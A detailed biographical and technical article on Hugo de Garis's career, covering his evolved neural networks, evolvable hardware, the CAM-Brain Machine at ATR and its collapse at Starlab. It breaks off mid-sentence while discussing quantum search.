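# Hugo de Garis: his career from evolvable hardware to the Artificial Brain Lab in Xiamen

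## Training in Brussels and the idea of evolvable hardware

Hugo de Garis (born in Sydney in 1947) is a retired computer scientist who spent about twenty years trying to build what he called artificial brains. By this he meant thousands of small neural networks, each the product of simulated evolution, connected to one another according to a human design. He was an early advocate of evolvable hardware, the use of simulated evolution to design electronic circuits. He later became known to a wider public for forecasting a war over whether humanity should build machines vastly more intelligent than itself. He held these posts:

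- **Until about 1992:** Université Libre de Bruxelles (ULB), Brussels, with a second affiliation at George Mason University in Virginia
- **About 1993 to 2000:** ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto, as head of its Brain Builder Group
- **2000 to 2001:** Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels
- **2001 to 2006:** Utah State University, as associate professor of computer science
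- **2006 to 2010:** Wuhan University and then Xiamen University, where he directed the Artificial Brain Lab

De Garis wrote in *Times Higher Education* that he moved from ATR to Starlab in February 2000. His post at Utah State University began on 10 September 2001, according to KurzweilAI's *AI researcher Hugo de Garis joins Utah State University Computer Science department* (2001). He retired in late 2010 and now makes free video courses in graduate mathematics and physics, according to his Atlantykron speaker page, *Professor Dr. Hugo de Garis (virtual guest)*.

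### From physics to artificial intelligence

De Garis began in theoretical physics. Walker's entry in an Australian science archive, *De Garis, Hugo* (1997), lists him as "possibly" a physics graduate of Monash University from about 1980. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew him a little, wrote in his profile *Hugo de Garis* that de Garis had worked with David Bohm, a physicist known for an unorthodox interpretation of quantum mechanics. This is plausible, since de Garis lived in England for a time and Bohm taught in London, but Goertzel gives no dates and mentions no joint work.

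De Garis then turned to AI and earned a doctorate at the ULB. The Krasnow Institute's *Dr. Hugo de Garis*, a 1999 seminar biography, dates the doctorate to 1991, while other biographies give 1992.

It is also slightly unclear where he worked between the thesis and ATR. His 1991 paper *Genetic programming artificial nervous systems artificial embryos and embryological electronics* lists him at both the ULB's research unit for AI and artificial life and the Center for Artificial Intelligence at George Mason. Piero Scaruffi's history of the field, *Intelligence is not Artificial*, places him at George Mason as early as 1990, so the American affiliation overlapped with his doctoral work. According to the Krasnow Institute, he had been in Japan for seven years in 1999, so he arrived around 1992, a year before his project at ATR started. Around that time he was collaborating with Tetsuya Higuchi,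 an engineer at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory. He may have worked there too, though co-authorship alone doesn't prove it.

### GenNets and LIZZY

An artificial neural network is a set of simple connected units, or "neurons", loosely modelled on brain cells. *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) describes one version for general readers, in which each neuron multiplies every signal (S) it receives from its neighbours by a number called a weight (W) and adds up the results. If the total, S₁W₁ + S₂W₂ + …, is greater than a threshold T, the neuron fires, and the further the total exceeds T, the stronger the output. The weights determine how the network turns inputs into outputs, so the practical problem is to find good weights.

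A genetic algorithm is one way to search for them. The programmer starts with a population of random bit strings ("chromosomes"), each of which codes for a candidate solution. The program decodes each string, tries it on the task and gives it a score, called its fitness. It discards the low scorers and copies the high scorers, flipping a few bits at random and sometimes combining pieces of two parents. Most of these changes make a string worse, but strings with the few helpful changes score higher, get copied more and spread through the population. After some hundreds of generations, the best string may do the task well.

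Others had combined the two techniques before de Garis. Scaruffi traces the idea to a 1975 book by John Holland, the pioneer of genetic algorithms, and lists attempts by Darrell Whitley and Lawrence Davis in 1988 and by Geoffrey Miller and Peter Todd in 1989. De Garis differed by letting the signals change over time. According to him and Korkin, earlier researchers had kept inputs and outputs constant, and he saw no reason for the restriction. His first success was a pair of simulated stick legs that learned to walk.

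De Garis (1996), in *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, outlines the method he had used in his thesis. Each network was fully connected, so every neuron sent its output to every neuron. To turn a network into a chromosome, he wrote each weight as a short run of bits and joined the runs end to end. As an illustration (the figures are not his), a network of 12 neurons has 12 × 12 = 144 weights. At 8 bits per weight, its chromosome is 1,152 bits long, and there are about 10³⁴⁷ possible chromosomes, far too many to try them all. Suppose the first bit of each weight gives its sign and the other seven its size in steps of 1/128, so that 01000000 stands for +0.5. A random mutation can then change the weight greatly or slightly. Flipping the first bit gives −0.5, while flipping the last gives about 0.508.

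To evaluate a chromosome, the program rebuilt the network from the string and ran it for a number of time steps. The neurons fed back into one another, so the outputs at one step influenced the next, and even steady inputs could produce a changing pattern, such as the swing of a leg. The program used these outputs to set the angles of the creature's leg joints and scored the resulting motion at the end of the run. For walking, the distance covered would be an obvious score.

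Evolution suited the problem because a genetic algorithm needs only a single fitness score at the end. Many other ways of training a network require the programmer to supply the correct output at every moment, and nobody knew the correct sequence of joint angles for a stick figure. De Garis later generalised this as the "complexity independence" of evolutionary algorithms, meaning that the internal complexity of the evolving system doesn't matter as long as its fitness keeps rising. He accepted that the resulting systems tend to be black boxes, and conceded that the approach "may not be good science".

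He called a network evolved this way a GenNet, and he used a library of them to run a simulated four-legged creature named LIZZY. *Genetic Programming*, Damerow's encyclopedia article on the 1991 paper, describes LIZZY as a lizard-like wire frame with a V-shaped antenna. De Garis evolved separate GenNets to make LIZZY walk straight, turn left, turn right, peck at food and mate. To make LIZZY switch smoothly between behaviours, he fed the outputs of the old GenNet into the inputs of the new one.

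Next he evolved detectors for properties such as a signal's frequency, its strength, and the difference in strength between two signals. A last group of modules worked like if-then rules, using the detectors' outputs to select a behaviour. LIZZY could then detect prey, mates and predators. It approached prey to eat and mates to mate, and it turned away from predators and fled.

De Garis recalled that virtually every network he tried to evolve "evolved successfully", and that this persuaded him that artificial brains were possible. That conclusion goes far beyond the evidence. Each GenNet had one narrow task with a score he could define in advance, and he chose LIZZY's modules and the connections between them himself. His repeated successes showed that evolution could produce good parts, but LIZZY had only a handful of modules, so it did not test whether thousands would work together.

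De Garis's claim to have been the first to evolve "neural net dynamics" looks reasonable, though his lead seems narrow. The Krasnow Institute biography dates this first to 1989. In 1996 he made the same claim with the caveat "as far as he is aware", citing a paper from 1991. He had presented the walking legs at a European AI conference in August 1990. Randall Beer and John Gallagher, who evolved dynamic neural networks for simulated creatures in the United States, issued a technical report on their work in 1991.

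He was running LIZZY on a Macintosh II, and each module he added made the creature move more slowly on the screen. According to de Garis and Korkin, the simulation became impractical with more than about a dozen modules. It slowed down because a single processor had to do all the multiplications in sequence. The 12-neuron network described above needs 144 multiplications per time step, so a dozen such modules need 1,728 and a thousand need 144,000.

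Evolving a module takes far more computation than running it. With a population of 100, 200 generations and 200 time steps per trial (again illustrative figures), evolving one module takes 576 million multiplications. De Garis already had in mind a robot kitten with a thousand behaviours, and an ordinary workstation was too slow for that.

### Two meanings of "genetic programming"

Nearly all of de Garis's early papers have the phrase "genetic programming" in their titles, which can mislead a modern reader. In the 1991 paper he defined it as "applied evolution", meaning the use of a genetic algorithm to build systems too complex to analyse. He evolved a string of numbers, the weights of a network whose general form he had fixed beforehand.

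John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, was using the same words in 1990 for something else. In an abstract reproduced in the bibliography that Langdon maintains, Koza proposed to search "the space of possible computer programs" for the fittest one. The candidates in his method are programs, usually in the form of trees. The formula x × x + 3 is a tree with "+" at the top, "x × x" on one branch and "3" on the other. When two programs breed, they exchange whole branches, so the offspring can differ from its parents in structure and length as well as in its numbers.

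Koza's meaning of "genetic programming" lasted. *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley's review of the field, defines the term as he did and uses "genetic algorithm" for the evolution of bit strings. By that standard, de Garis's early work applied genetic algorithms to neural networks. Damerow's summary blurs the difference by describing programs that breed with one another, which fits Koza's work better than LIZZY. His different usage did not keep de Garis at the margins of the field. He wrote the 1993 survey *An Overview of Evolutionary Computation* with Spears, De Jong and two others, a group that included several of the field's leading figures.

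### Darwin machines

De Garis used the name "Darwin machine" for a device that would evolve its own structure, before he had any particular chip in mind. In the 1991 paper, he predicted that such machines would grow electronic circuits and test them on the spot. He hoped this would start a new field of "embryonics", short for embryological electronics.

The paper's second project, EMBRYO, was a first attempt at growth. It used a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states. At every tick of a clock, all the cells update together according to a fixed rule, which determines each cell's new state from its own state and those of its neighbours. In EMBRYO, a cell was either alive or dead, and the chromosome coded for the rules by which cells came to life and died. De Garis set a triangle as the target shape. According to Damerow, the best evolved rules grew a patch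 of living cells that overlapped with the triangle by 93%. De Garis planned to go on to three-dimensional embryos in the shape of human babies.

In the summer of 1992, an electrical engineer at George Mason University told de Garis about the technology he had been missing, field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). An FPGA is a chip with many small logic blocks. The user sets what each block computes and how the blocks connect by loading a string of bits, called the configuration, into the chip. Engineers liked FPGAs because they could correct a mistake by loading a new string. Some types store the configuration in ordinary rewritable memory, so they can be reconfigured any number of times.

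De Garis noticed that a configuration string looks just like a chromosome. A genetic algorithm could generate a population of strings, load each one into the chip, measure how well the resulting circuit performed, and breed from the best. Nobody would have to design the circuit, and every test would run at the speed of electronics instead of the speed of a simulation on a Macintosh. He began promoting the idea to his colleagues as "evolvable hardware". In 1993 he also considered using hardware accelerators, special machines that speed up the simulation of digital circuits. At the time, he thought a Darwin machine was a year or two away.

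Evolution begins with random strings, and a random configuration could destroy many of the chips then on sale. De Garis and Korkin credit much of the field's growth to the XC6200 series from the Californian company Xilinx. These chips tolerated random strings, Xilinx had published their internal layout, and a user could change a few bits without reloading the whole chip. Xilinx later dropped the series, which left researchers in the field "a bit out in the cold", as de Garis and Korkin wrote in 2001.

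### Who created evolvable hardware

The Krasnow Institute biography says de Garis created evolvable hardware in 1992. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so this is probably his own claim. It is well supported for the concept and the vocabulary. He was arguing for the idea in print by 1993, and he coined the distinction between "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" evolution, which other researchers adopted. In extrinsic evolution, a computer simulates the candidate circuits and only the winner goes onto a chip, while in intrinsic evolution every candidate runs on a real chip.

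The claim is weaker for experiments. *Evolving Hardware with Genetic Learning: A First Step Towards Building a Darwin Machine*, an early paper from 1993, lists Higuchi first and de Garis fifth among six authors. The subtitle uses a term that de Garis had used in his own titles since 1990, which suggests that his thinking shaped the project, but the order of names suggests that Higuchi led it. Higuchi also stayed with the subject. Gordon and Bentley cite his group for fast pattern-recognition circuits and for hardware that learned to imitate a robot's controller so that it could take over if the controller failed. He later edited the book *Evolvable Hardware* with Liu and Yao.

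Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran the experiment closest to what de Garis had imagined in 1992. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, he reports the first use of evolution directly on the configuration of an FPGA. He scored each circuit's fitness by measuring it on the physical chip rather than in simulation, so evolution could exploit any behaviour of the silicon, including effects that a human designer would exclude. The result was a highly efficient circuit with richer dynamics than conventional methods allow. If his claim to be first is correct, neither de Garis nor Higuchi had already done this on an FPGA.

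"Co-founder" therefore seems about right, while "creator" is too strong. De Garis saw early what reprogrammable chips made possible and gave the field the name it kept, but Higuchi and Thompson did much of the work showing that hardware could be evolved.

When de Garis started the CAM-Brain Project at ATR in 1993, he judged evolvable hardware too immature to use for his first artificial brain. As a compromise, he set out to grow its networks from cellular automata in ordinary computer memory, which was cheap and plentiful.

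## ATR in Kyoto and the CAM-Brain Machine

In a 1994 article about what he planned to build at ATR, de Garis wrote that he had held a postdoctoral fellowship in 1992 at Higuchi's institute, the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, before moving to ATR. He wanted to build an artificial brain by 2001 that would control a robot kitten with a thousand behaviours. The CAM-Brain Project was named after the "cellular automata machines" in which the networks would grow, and its headline aim was a billion neurons.

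De Garis arrived at the figure of a billion neurons by extrapolation. Memory was so cheap that the bottleneck was the speed of updating the cells. He assumed that electronics would double in both speed and density every two years. Over eight years, speed and density together would improve by a factor of 16 × 16 = 256, taking a machine from 200 million cell updates a second to about 51 billion. He estimated that a hundred such machines could evolve a billion neurons in about two months. He noted that this left out the time people would need to think about what to evolve.

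By December 1998 the figure for the following year was at most 40 million neurons, although the group maintained that a billion was "still reachable if we really want". Both numbers are counts of the neurons a machine could hold, which is a poor measure of what the neurons could do.

Six people at ATR were working on the project in late 1995, two of them master's students. Katsunori Shimohara ran the laboratory. Felix Gers transferred de Garis's early software to special hardware and worked with him on a simpler neural model. Michael Korkin, whose Colorado company Genobyte built the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM), implemented that model in electronics. Norberto Eiji Nawa worked with Korkin on a code for turning pulses into numbers, and the reverse conversion is named after Michael Hough. Andrzej Buller, who divided his time between ATR and the Technical University of Gdansk, studied modules that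 could store a memory.

### From 160,000 rules to one-bit signals

De Garis's first design grew networks as trails of cells on a grid. The chromosome was a list of instructions such as "extend", "turn left" or "split", which travelled down the middle of a trail and took effect at its tip. Some trails were axons, which carry signals away from a neuron, and others were dendrites, which carry signals to one. Where an axon met a dendrite, they formed a junction called a synapse. A signal weakened as it travelled from the synapse along the dendrite, so the dendrite's length served as the connection's weight.

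De Garis wrote the rules for all this by hand. Two trails could collide in so many ways that he feared the coding would take years. The two-dimensional version, which he finished in the summer of 1994, needed 11,000 rules. He used it to evolve an oscillator, which took a full day on a workstation, and a simple retina whose outputs gave the velocity of a line crossing 16 detector neurons.

The three-dimensional version let trails grow past one another instead of colliding, but it had more than 160,000 rules by April 1996. Rotating each rule into its 24 possible orientations brought the total to nearly four million. The group's special hardware, MIT's CAM-8, looked up each cell's next state in a table with about 65,000 entries.

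Gers and de Garis (1997) replaced this design with a much simpler one. They cut the number of cell behaviours to two and spread the chromosome over the whole grid, so that every cell held growth instructions from the start. The group then reduced each signal to a single bit to fit the model on Xilinx's XC6264 chips, part of the XC6200 series. At each clock tick, a cell either sends a pulse or sends nothing. They named this version CoDi-1Bit, with "CoDi" standing for "Collect and Distribute". De Garis's thesis networks had used signals of 8 to 10 bits, and he acknowledged that the restriction to one bit might make modules harder to evolve.

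### How a CoDi-1Bit module works

The main account of the model is *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* by de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000). Its cover is dated 18 April 2000, but they wrote the text in December 1998, before Genobyte had delivered the machine, so its figures for the CBM are specifications rather than measurements.

A module is a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 cells, each with six neighbours, one per face. Each block of 2 × 2 × 3 cells has room for one neuron, so a module can hold at most 13,824 ÷ 12 = 1,152 neurons.

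At the start of the growth phase, some cells in the cube are neurons and the rest are blank, but every cell already holds six bits of the chromosome. Each neuron repeatedly sends out two signals, "grow dendrite" and "grow axon", in different directions. A blank cell that receives one of them becomes a dendrite or axon cell and passes the signal on. Its six bits determine where the signal goes next: straight ahead, to one side, in several directions at once, or nowhere. Branching trees of dendrite and axon cells spread from the neurons through the cube.

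The growth instructions take up 13,824 × 6 = 82,944 of the full chromosome's 91,008 bits. The other 8,064 bits, exactly seven per possible neuron, presumably encode the neurons' positions and orientations and which of their inputs are inhibitory.

In the signalling phase, pulses run along the finished trees. A dendrite cell collects pulses from up to five neighbours and passes the result to the sixth. An axon cell copies a pulse from one neighbour to the other five. A neuron adds 1 to a running total for each excitatory pulse, subtracts 1 for each inhibitory pulse, and fires when the total exceeds a threshold.

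Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues (1999), in *CoDi Technique*, simulated a version with a threshold of 1. Suppose two excitatory pulses and one inhibitory pulse reach a neuron at the same tick. The total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the neuron keeps the total and doesn't fire. If one more excitatory pulse arrives at the next tick, the total becomes 2, and the neuron fires and returns to zero. Every pulse here counts as plus or minus one, and evolution mostly changes the wiring, whereas in LIZZY's networks it had adjusted the weights.

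Because the signals were one bit each, the group needed a way to represent a number as a string of pulses. They tried counting the pulses in a time window, but this was too slow. In a brain with chains of 20 or 30 modules, the delays would add up, and the kitten might react to a waving finger many seconds late.

They settled on a code in which every pulse adds a fixed curve to the output. In a simplified example, de Garis and his co-authors use the curve 1, 4, 9, 5, −2. A single pulse produces those values over five ticks. A second pulse one tick later adds the same values shifted by one place, so together they give 1, 5, 13, 14, 3, −2. Hough's algorithm converts a smooth signal into pulses by subtracting the curve wherever it fits beneath what is left of the signal. In one test, converting a signal into pulses and back changed it by about 2%.

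In the last phase, scoring, the user provides the inputs and the exact output curve the module should produce. The machine runs the module, turns its pulses into a curve and adds up the differences from the target at every tick, with a smaller sum meaning a fitter module.

### The machine and its advertised speed

Korkin's design had 72 FPGAs, each with a block of 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 cells. Together, their 13,824 cells could hold a whole module, and all of its cells could change state at once. With a clock of 8.25 to 11 MHz, the machine could perform 114 to 152 billion cell updates a second, more than twice what de Garis had forecast for a machine of 2001. The chips also carried out mutation and recombination, while an attached PC selected which chromosomes would breed. In *Hugo de Garis*, Goertzel put the price at $400,000.

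De Garis and colleagues compared the CBM with the CAM-8. Margolus (1993), in *CAM-8*, described the older machine as a sort of personal computer for cellular automata and gave its speed as about 200 million updates a second for cells of 16 bits. A long evolutionary run has a population of 100 and 600 generations, which makes 60,000 evaluations. Each evaluation updates 13,824 cells up to 1,000 times:

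60,000 × 13,824 × 1,000 ≈ 829 billion updates

The CAM-8 takes 69 minutes to evolve one module. At its top speed, the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM) would take about 5.5 seconds. For an "insect-like" brain of 10,000 modules, this would cut the total time from almost 500 days to about 15 hours.

The group nevertheless advertised "about a second" per module. That figure fits a smaller run. Leitl (1997), in *"CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)" Contract Signed!*, forwarded a notice in which de Garis promised a module in less than a second, with a population of 100 and about 100 generations. Such a run requires 10,000 evaluations and 138 billion updates, which would take 0.9 seconds at top speed. De Garis later wrote "a few seconds" in an account quoted in the online post *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. Either way, the CBM was far faster than the CAM-8.

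The CBM was also built to run the finished brain. Its memory could store 32,768 modules, or about 37.7 million neurons, the source of the 40 million figure. The chips could hold only one module at a time, so the machine loaded a module, ran it for 96 ticks, saved its output pulses for the modules connected to it, and went on to the next. A human designer specified the connections, which the machine stored as a list.

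With a full memory, each module would get about 288 updates a second, in three turns of 96 ticks. De Garis and his co-authors had written that controlling a robot takes 50 to 100 updates per module, 10 to 20 times a second, or at least 500 updates a second. By this standard, the CBM could run a brain of 10,000 modules, with over 900 updates a second for each, but was too slow for a brain that filled its memory. In November 1999 Buller and colleagues reported a larger capacity of 64,640 modules and 74.5 million neurons. The top speed hadn't risen, so filling the extra memory would leave each module with even fewer updates a second.

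### Tests on simulated modules

The published tests from the ATR years were software simulations of single, unconnected modules and did not use the CBM.

De Garis and his co-authors began with XOR (exclusive or), a function whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. They ran a module for 64 ticks on each of the four input combinations and gave it one point per correct output, for a maximum of 256. With a population of 15, the best module scored 240 after about 20 generations. Almost all of its errors came in the first seven or eight ticks, while the signals were still crossing the module, so it had essentially solved the task.

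They wrote that a failure on XOR would have cast doubt on the whole approach. The success is weaker evidence in its favor, because they also described dendrite cells as combining their inputs by XOR, so evolution may only have had to bring the two signals together.

The timer was harder. Its inputs fired constantly, and the output had to be 30 zeros, then 20 ones, then 20 zeros. A module of about 4,000 cells and 150 neurons produced this output perfectly after about 150 generations, and after 50 when the group packed in more neurons. For the multiple timer, the group extended the target to five blocks: 30 zeros, 20 ones, 24 zeros, 16 ones and 20 zeros. Correct outputs in the early blocks earned more points, so that modules would evolve the correct beginning first. The best module reached 0.957 of the maximum score after about 100 generations, and its errors were at the boundaries between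 blocks.

Other modules responded to their inputs. One produced 42 more ones over 90 ticks when a "switch" input was off than when it was on. Another distinguished between square waves with periods of 6 and 10 ticks, and its outputs for the two differed by 48 ones.

De Garis and his co-authors were proudest of a line-motion detector. They modelled it on cells David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the cat's brain that respond to lines moving at particular orientations and speeds. The input was a 12 × 12 grid of neurons. In the first condition, the rows fired one after another from top to bottom, like a horizontal line moving down the visual field. In the second, 12 random neurons fired at each tick. The best module output 35 more 1s for the moving line than for the noise.

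They called this "quite an achievement", but the module only had the easy task of distinguishing a moving line from noise. Hubel and Wiesel's cells also distinguish one line from another, and the group didn't report a test with a line that moved upwards or had a different orientation.

Buller and his colleagues tested their best module more rigorously. This memory unit had to start firing after four consecutive pulses on one input and stop after four on another. It scored a perfect 1.0 on 32 examples that had not been used to evolve it. It also worked with three pulses instead of four, and almost properly with two. Volunteers in Gdansk helped produce these results by running hundreds of evolutions on their home PCs. The memory unit was relevant to whether modules could learn, a question de Garis had only recently begun to consider. He had originally planned for modules to stay fixed after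 evolution, but pulses that keep circulating after an input stops can serve as a memory.

Buller's group acknowledged how limited these results were. Neural networks trained by other methods could already read handwriting and drive cars, while CoDi modules could convert a frequency into a delay or act as a simple switch with a memory. The group compared CoDi to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which was also far less useful than a train. A weak start doesn't rule out later success, but the analogy gives no reason to expect it here. Their better argument was that designers could keep adding modules to a working system, though the single-module tests could not show whether such a system would work.

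Nobody understood how the line-motion detector worked. De Garis had conceded this drawback of evolved systems before, and he and his co-authors now presented it as an acceptable trade-off: "superior engineering, but inferior science". They argued that an evolved circuit could outperform anything a human could design, and that with millions of modules hardly anyone would care how a particular one worked.

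The "inferior science" half is easy to accept, but the tests do not support the other half, since an engineer can readily design a timer or a one-bit memory. Not knowing the inner workings is also a practical problem, because if a brain of 10,000 modules malfunctions, its builders will want to know which module is at fault and why.

### Robokoneko and the need for a target

The first brain was to control Robokoneko, a life-sized robot kitten whose name combines the Japanese words for robot, child and cat. It was to be about 25 cm long, with a camera, microphones, touch sensors and 23 motors: 14 in the legs, 3 in the neck, 2 in the torso, 2 in the tail, 1 for the mouth and 1 for the camera's zoom. A radio link would connect it to the CBM, which was far too big to fit inside.

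The group chose a kitten partly for strategic reasons. Anyone could judge its behaviour without a PhD, and the group hoped that media attention would bring funding after 2001. De Garis set an informal test of success in an interview with Bashor (1999), in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*. The kitten had to be able to amuse an average person for half an hour.

The group could not evolve the robot kitten's movements on the robot itself, because each trial would last as long as the movement. At ten seconds per trial (an illustrative figure), 60,000 trials would take almost a week of non-stop walking for a single module. The group planned instead to use a commercial simulation program, Working Model 3D, in which an evolving module would drive the motors of a simulated kitten. They admitted that this gave up much of the advantage of evolving at hardware speed, but called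 it "a necessary evil" and expected motion control to account for only a small share of the modules.

Movement was also a poor fit for the CBM's scoring circuit. In Brussels, de Garis could score LIZZY on how it moved, without knowing the correct joint angles. The CBM scored a module by comparing its output with a target curve, so the user had to know the right output at every tick. De Garis and his co-authors wrote that evolution needed no knowledge of how to achieve a function "as long as the desired input/output function is known". Goertzel saw this requirement as the machine's main limitation. In learning to deal with other minds, for example, there is often no single correct output for each input.

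The limitation matters less for recognition. A designer can ask for a high output when a certain pattern appears and a low output otherwise, and the group planned to present several examples of each in one run. But someone would still have to divide the kitten's behaviour into thousands of tasks with known answers. De Garis and his co-authors allowed half an hour of human thought per module, so four engineers could specify 32,000 modules in two years. That schedule leaves little time for failed attempts, and they conceded that not every module evolves as its designer wishes. They expected the overall architecture of the brain to be even harder.

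### Delivery and departure

ATR signed its contract with Korkin on 24 December 1996, with the full machine due by the end of 1997. In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, a talk abstract from that year, de Garis expected to have the machine, the kitten and an architecture for 10,000 modules by the same date. He still expected to reach a billion neurons by 2001. Genobyte delivered the CBM to ATR in May 1999, about a year and a half late.

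In January 1999 de Garis told Bashor that his task for the year was to design the brain's architecture, starting with one module and working up to 32,000. Shortly before he left ATR, he described creating an architecture as the challenge for his new group at Starlab in 2000. He moved there that February, nine months after the CBM arrived. Some of the first experiments on the real hardware appeared only in 2001, in *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)*, a paper by de Garis, De Penning and colleagues.

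Goertzel attributes the move to frustration with Japanese culture and quotes de Garis as "enraged" by its suppression of individualism and intolerance of western criticism. Goertzel describes the brain-building project as half done at that point. De Garis had the machine he wanted but had not yet designed a brain for it to run.

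## Starlab and Utah State University, 2000 to 2006

Starlab, where de Garis meant to design his artificial brain, was a private laboratory in Brussels, founded in 1996 for long-term research. About three years later it had 60 researchers from 28 countries, according to Digital Journal, and companies such as Adidas, Levi Strauss and Samsonite were financing its inventions. One group was putting sensors and tiny computers into clothes, while others worked on stem cells, quantum computing and the physics of time travel. An artificial brain fit in with these projects, but Starlab depended heavily on outside investors.

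De Garis became head of Starlab's Brain Builder Group. Starlab paid his salary and bought its own CBM. He had also invested $100,000 of his own money in the laboratory. In *Hugo de Garis*, Goertzel described "serious funding problems" and thought Starlab wasn't giving brain building the support it needed.

The reported million-dollar grant from a Belgian government remains unconfirmed. Goertzel doesn't mention it, and neither does de Garis in his 2002 account of the Starlab years. The grant would have paid for the machine twice over, yet Starlab left part of the bill unpaid. The grant is still possible, since the government could have promised the money without paying it, or restricted it to salaries.

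### The 75 million neurons and the Guinness record

Shortly before the move, de Garis wrote in Times Higher Education that the robot kitten would have the world's first artificial brain, with 64,000 modules and 75 million neurons. He was also planning a second machine, the CBM-2, for a billion neurons.

This was the larger capacity that Buller's group had reported in 1999, and it presumably came from extra memory. The total is for modules with a neuron at all 1,152 available sites. De Garis and Korkin explain that one bit of the chromosome determines whether a site gets a neuron. A random chromosome fills about half the sites, so a brain built at this size might have had closer to 37 million neurons.

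It would also have been too slow to control a robot, with about 145 updates a second for each module instead of the required 500.

The machine nevertheless entered the 2001 *Guinness Book of World Records*. *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, a short profile of Korkin's company, gives the record as "World's Most Complex Artificial Brain", while Goertzel gives it as "World's Largest Artificial Brain". Both titles are misleading, because the memory could hold 74.5 million neurons but nobody had evolved and connected the modules to fill it.

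The profile also describes a virtual Robokoneko that walked, jumped and pranced on Korkin's laptop. Its movements had evolved over several thousand generations. The profile attributes them to the CBM's neural network, but Korkin said the chromosome was the sequence of motor actions itself, so evolution was apparently adjusting the movements directly, without a neural network.

This matches the procedure that de Garis and Korkin had planned. Motions evolved in simulation would become target curves for the CBM, which would then evolve modules to reproduce them. This met the CBM's need for exact targets, but it meant that the motor modules would only copy movements that already existed. In a software simulation, a module followed an arbitrary curve fairly well, but only for a limited time, so de Garis and Korkin planned to divide long movements into time slices, with a separate module for each.

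### Experiments on the real machine

The plan was still to start with single modules and build up to a full brain, which would now have 64,000 modules. De Garis and Korkin estimated that this would take 16 people two years. Research on a CBM began in December 1999, while de Garis was still at ATR. He and Korkin expected the kitten to be running around the laboratory in about two years.

The published hardware results are about single modules. De Garis and colleagues presented their early experiments at a NASA workshop in California in 2001. *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (De Garis, Buller and colleagues, 2001) reported similar work at a congress in Seoul. Both abstracts give the example of a run of 100 generations with a population of 100, which took a few seconds. Neither abstract gives tasks or scores, so they support the claim about speed but don't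 show how good the modules were.

Also according to both abstracts, individual modules must be good enough before anyone can build a brain from them. So de Garis was still testing the quality of his modules two years after Genobyte delivered the first machine.

*The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)*, the journal article that followed (De Garis and Korkin, 2002), still describes the robot kitten's brain as a plan that Starlab would carry out "starting in 2001". By the time the article appeared, Starlab no longer existed. Nothing in the published work suggests that an evolved multi-module brain ever controlled Robokoneko, either as a robot or as a simulation.

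Buller kept working on related ideas at ATR. *Pulsed para-neural network (PPNN) synthesis in a 3-D cellular automata space* (Buller, Eeckhaut and Joachimczak, 2002) described networks of three kinds of cells that send pulses to their nearest neighbours. A companion project used such a network to make a robot kitten catch a robot mouse. These networks seem to have been designed rather than evolved, so they are not evidence for de Garis's method.

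### How the project ended

De Garis gave his version of the end in summer 2002, and *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* reproduces it. Starlab's $500,000 machine arrived in summer 2000. The building had inadequate air conditioning, and its power often failed when someone switched the machine on. De Garis believed this gave Starlab's chief executive the impression that the machine was defective. It worked properly once Starlab had moved to a larger building. De Garis dates the move to November 2001, but Starlab had already failed by then, so he probably meant November 2000.

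Meanwhile, Starlab had not paid the hardware designer in full. De Garis doesn't name the designer, who must be Korkin. The designer sent the chief executive a threatening email, then switched the machine off through the internet connection he used to update its firmware. De Garis was reluctant to press for payment because of his own investment in Starlab. In mid-2001 he left for his summer conferences, expecting a bridge loan to settle the bill. Starlab went bankrupt instead, and de Garis had seen the machine run for only about a month.

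This is one party's account of a bitter dispute, and neither Korkin nor Starlab appears to have published a reply, though the Genobyte profile helps explain Korkin's position. ATR owned the intellectual rights to the machine, and Genobyte had negotiated a licence to build it and sell it to others. Korkin had developed it with a team of seven. An unpaid bill on a half-million-dollar machine was a serious matter for such a small company, and he had few other ways to put pressure on a customer in Brussels.

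De Garis blamed the bankruptcy for ending the project, but by his own account the machine was already off when Starlab failed. Starlab would probably have failed anyway, because it had lost important investors when the dot-com boom collapsed.

The bankruptcy also doesn't explain why work stopped elsewhere. De Garis said there were four CBMs: one in Japan, two in Europe and Korkin's own in the United States. He guessed that the machines in Japan and Europe were sitting unused, because Korkin had stopped working on the project. The ATR laboratory where the project began had closed in February 2001.

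De Garis maintained that an artificial brain "could have happened in 2001/2002". This seems optimistic. Even without the dispute, his group would have had to go from single modules to tens of thousands of connected ones in about a year, and it had not published results for even a small connected system on the hardware.

### Utah State and quantum search

De Garis was already an adjunct professor at Utah State University when he joined Starlab, and his new post at the university was on the tenure track. He told KurzweilAI that he would build a second-generation machine with "a more evolvable neural net model" and the newest Xilinx chips. After that, he expected to produce a new machine and brain every five years until chip components reached the size of atoms around 2020.

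His wish for a more evolvable model suggests that the one-bit modules had disappointed him, although he and Korkin had called them evolvable enough for most purposes. In summer 2002 he was still looking for funding. He and his assistants had learned to program the chips themselves, so that no outside designer could cut them off again.

By then his group was also working on quantum algorithms for choosing neural networks. An ordinary memory of N bits holds one string of bits at a time, while N quantum bits, or qubits, can be in a superposition of all 2ᴺ strings. Each string has a number called its amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the probability of finding that string when someone measures the qubits.

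De Garis argued that evolutionary algorithms are necessary only because a classical computer can test just a sample of the possible chromosomes. He wrote that a quantum computer could evaluate all 2ᴺ at once, which made evolutionary computing "redundant". He drew the same contrast in a 2003 conference paper with Gaur and Sriram, *Quantum versus Evolutionary Systems: Total versus Sampled Search*.

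He was right that a quantum computer can calculate the fitness f(x) of every chromosome x in a single superposition:

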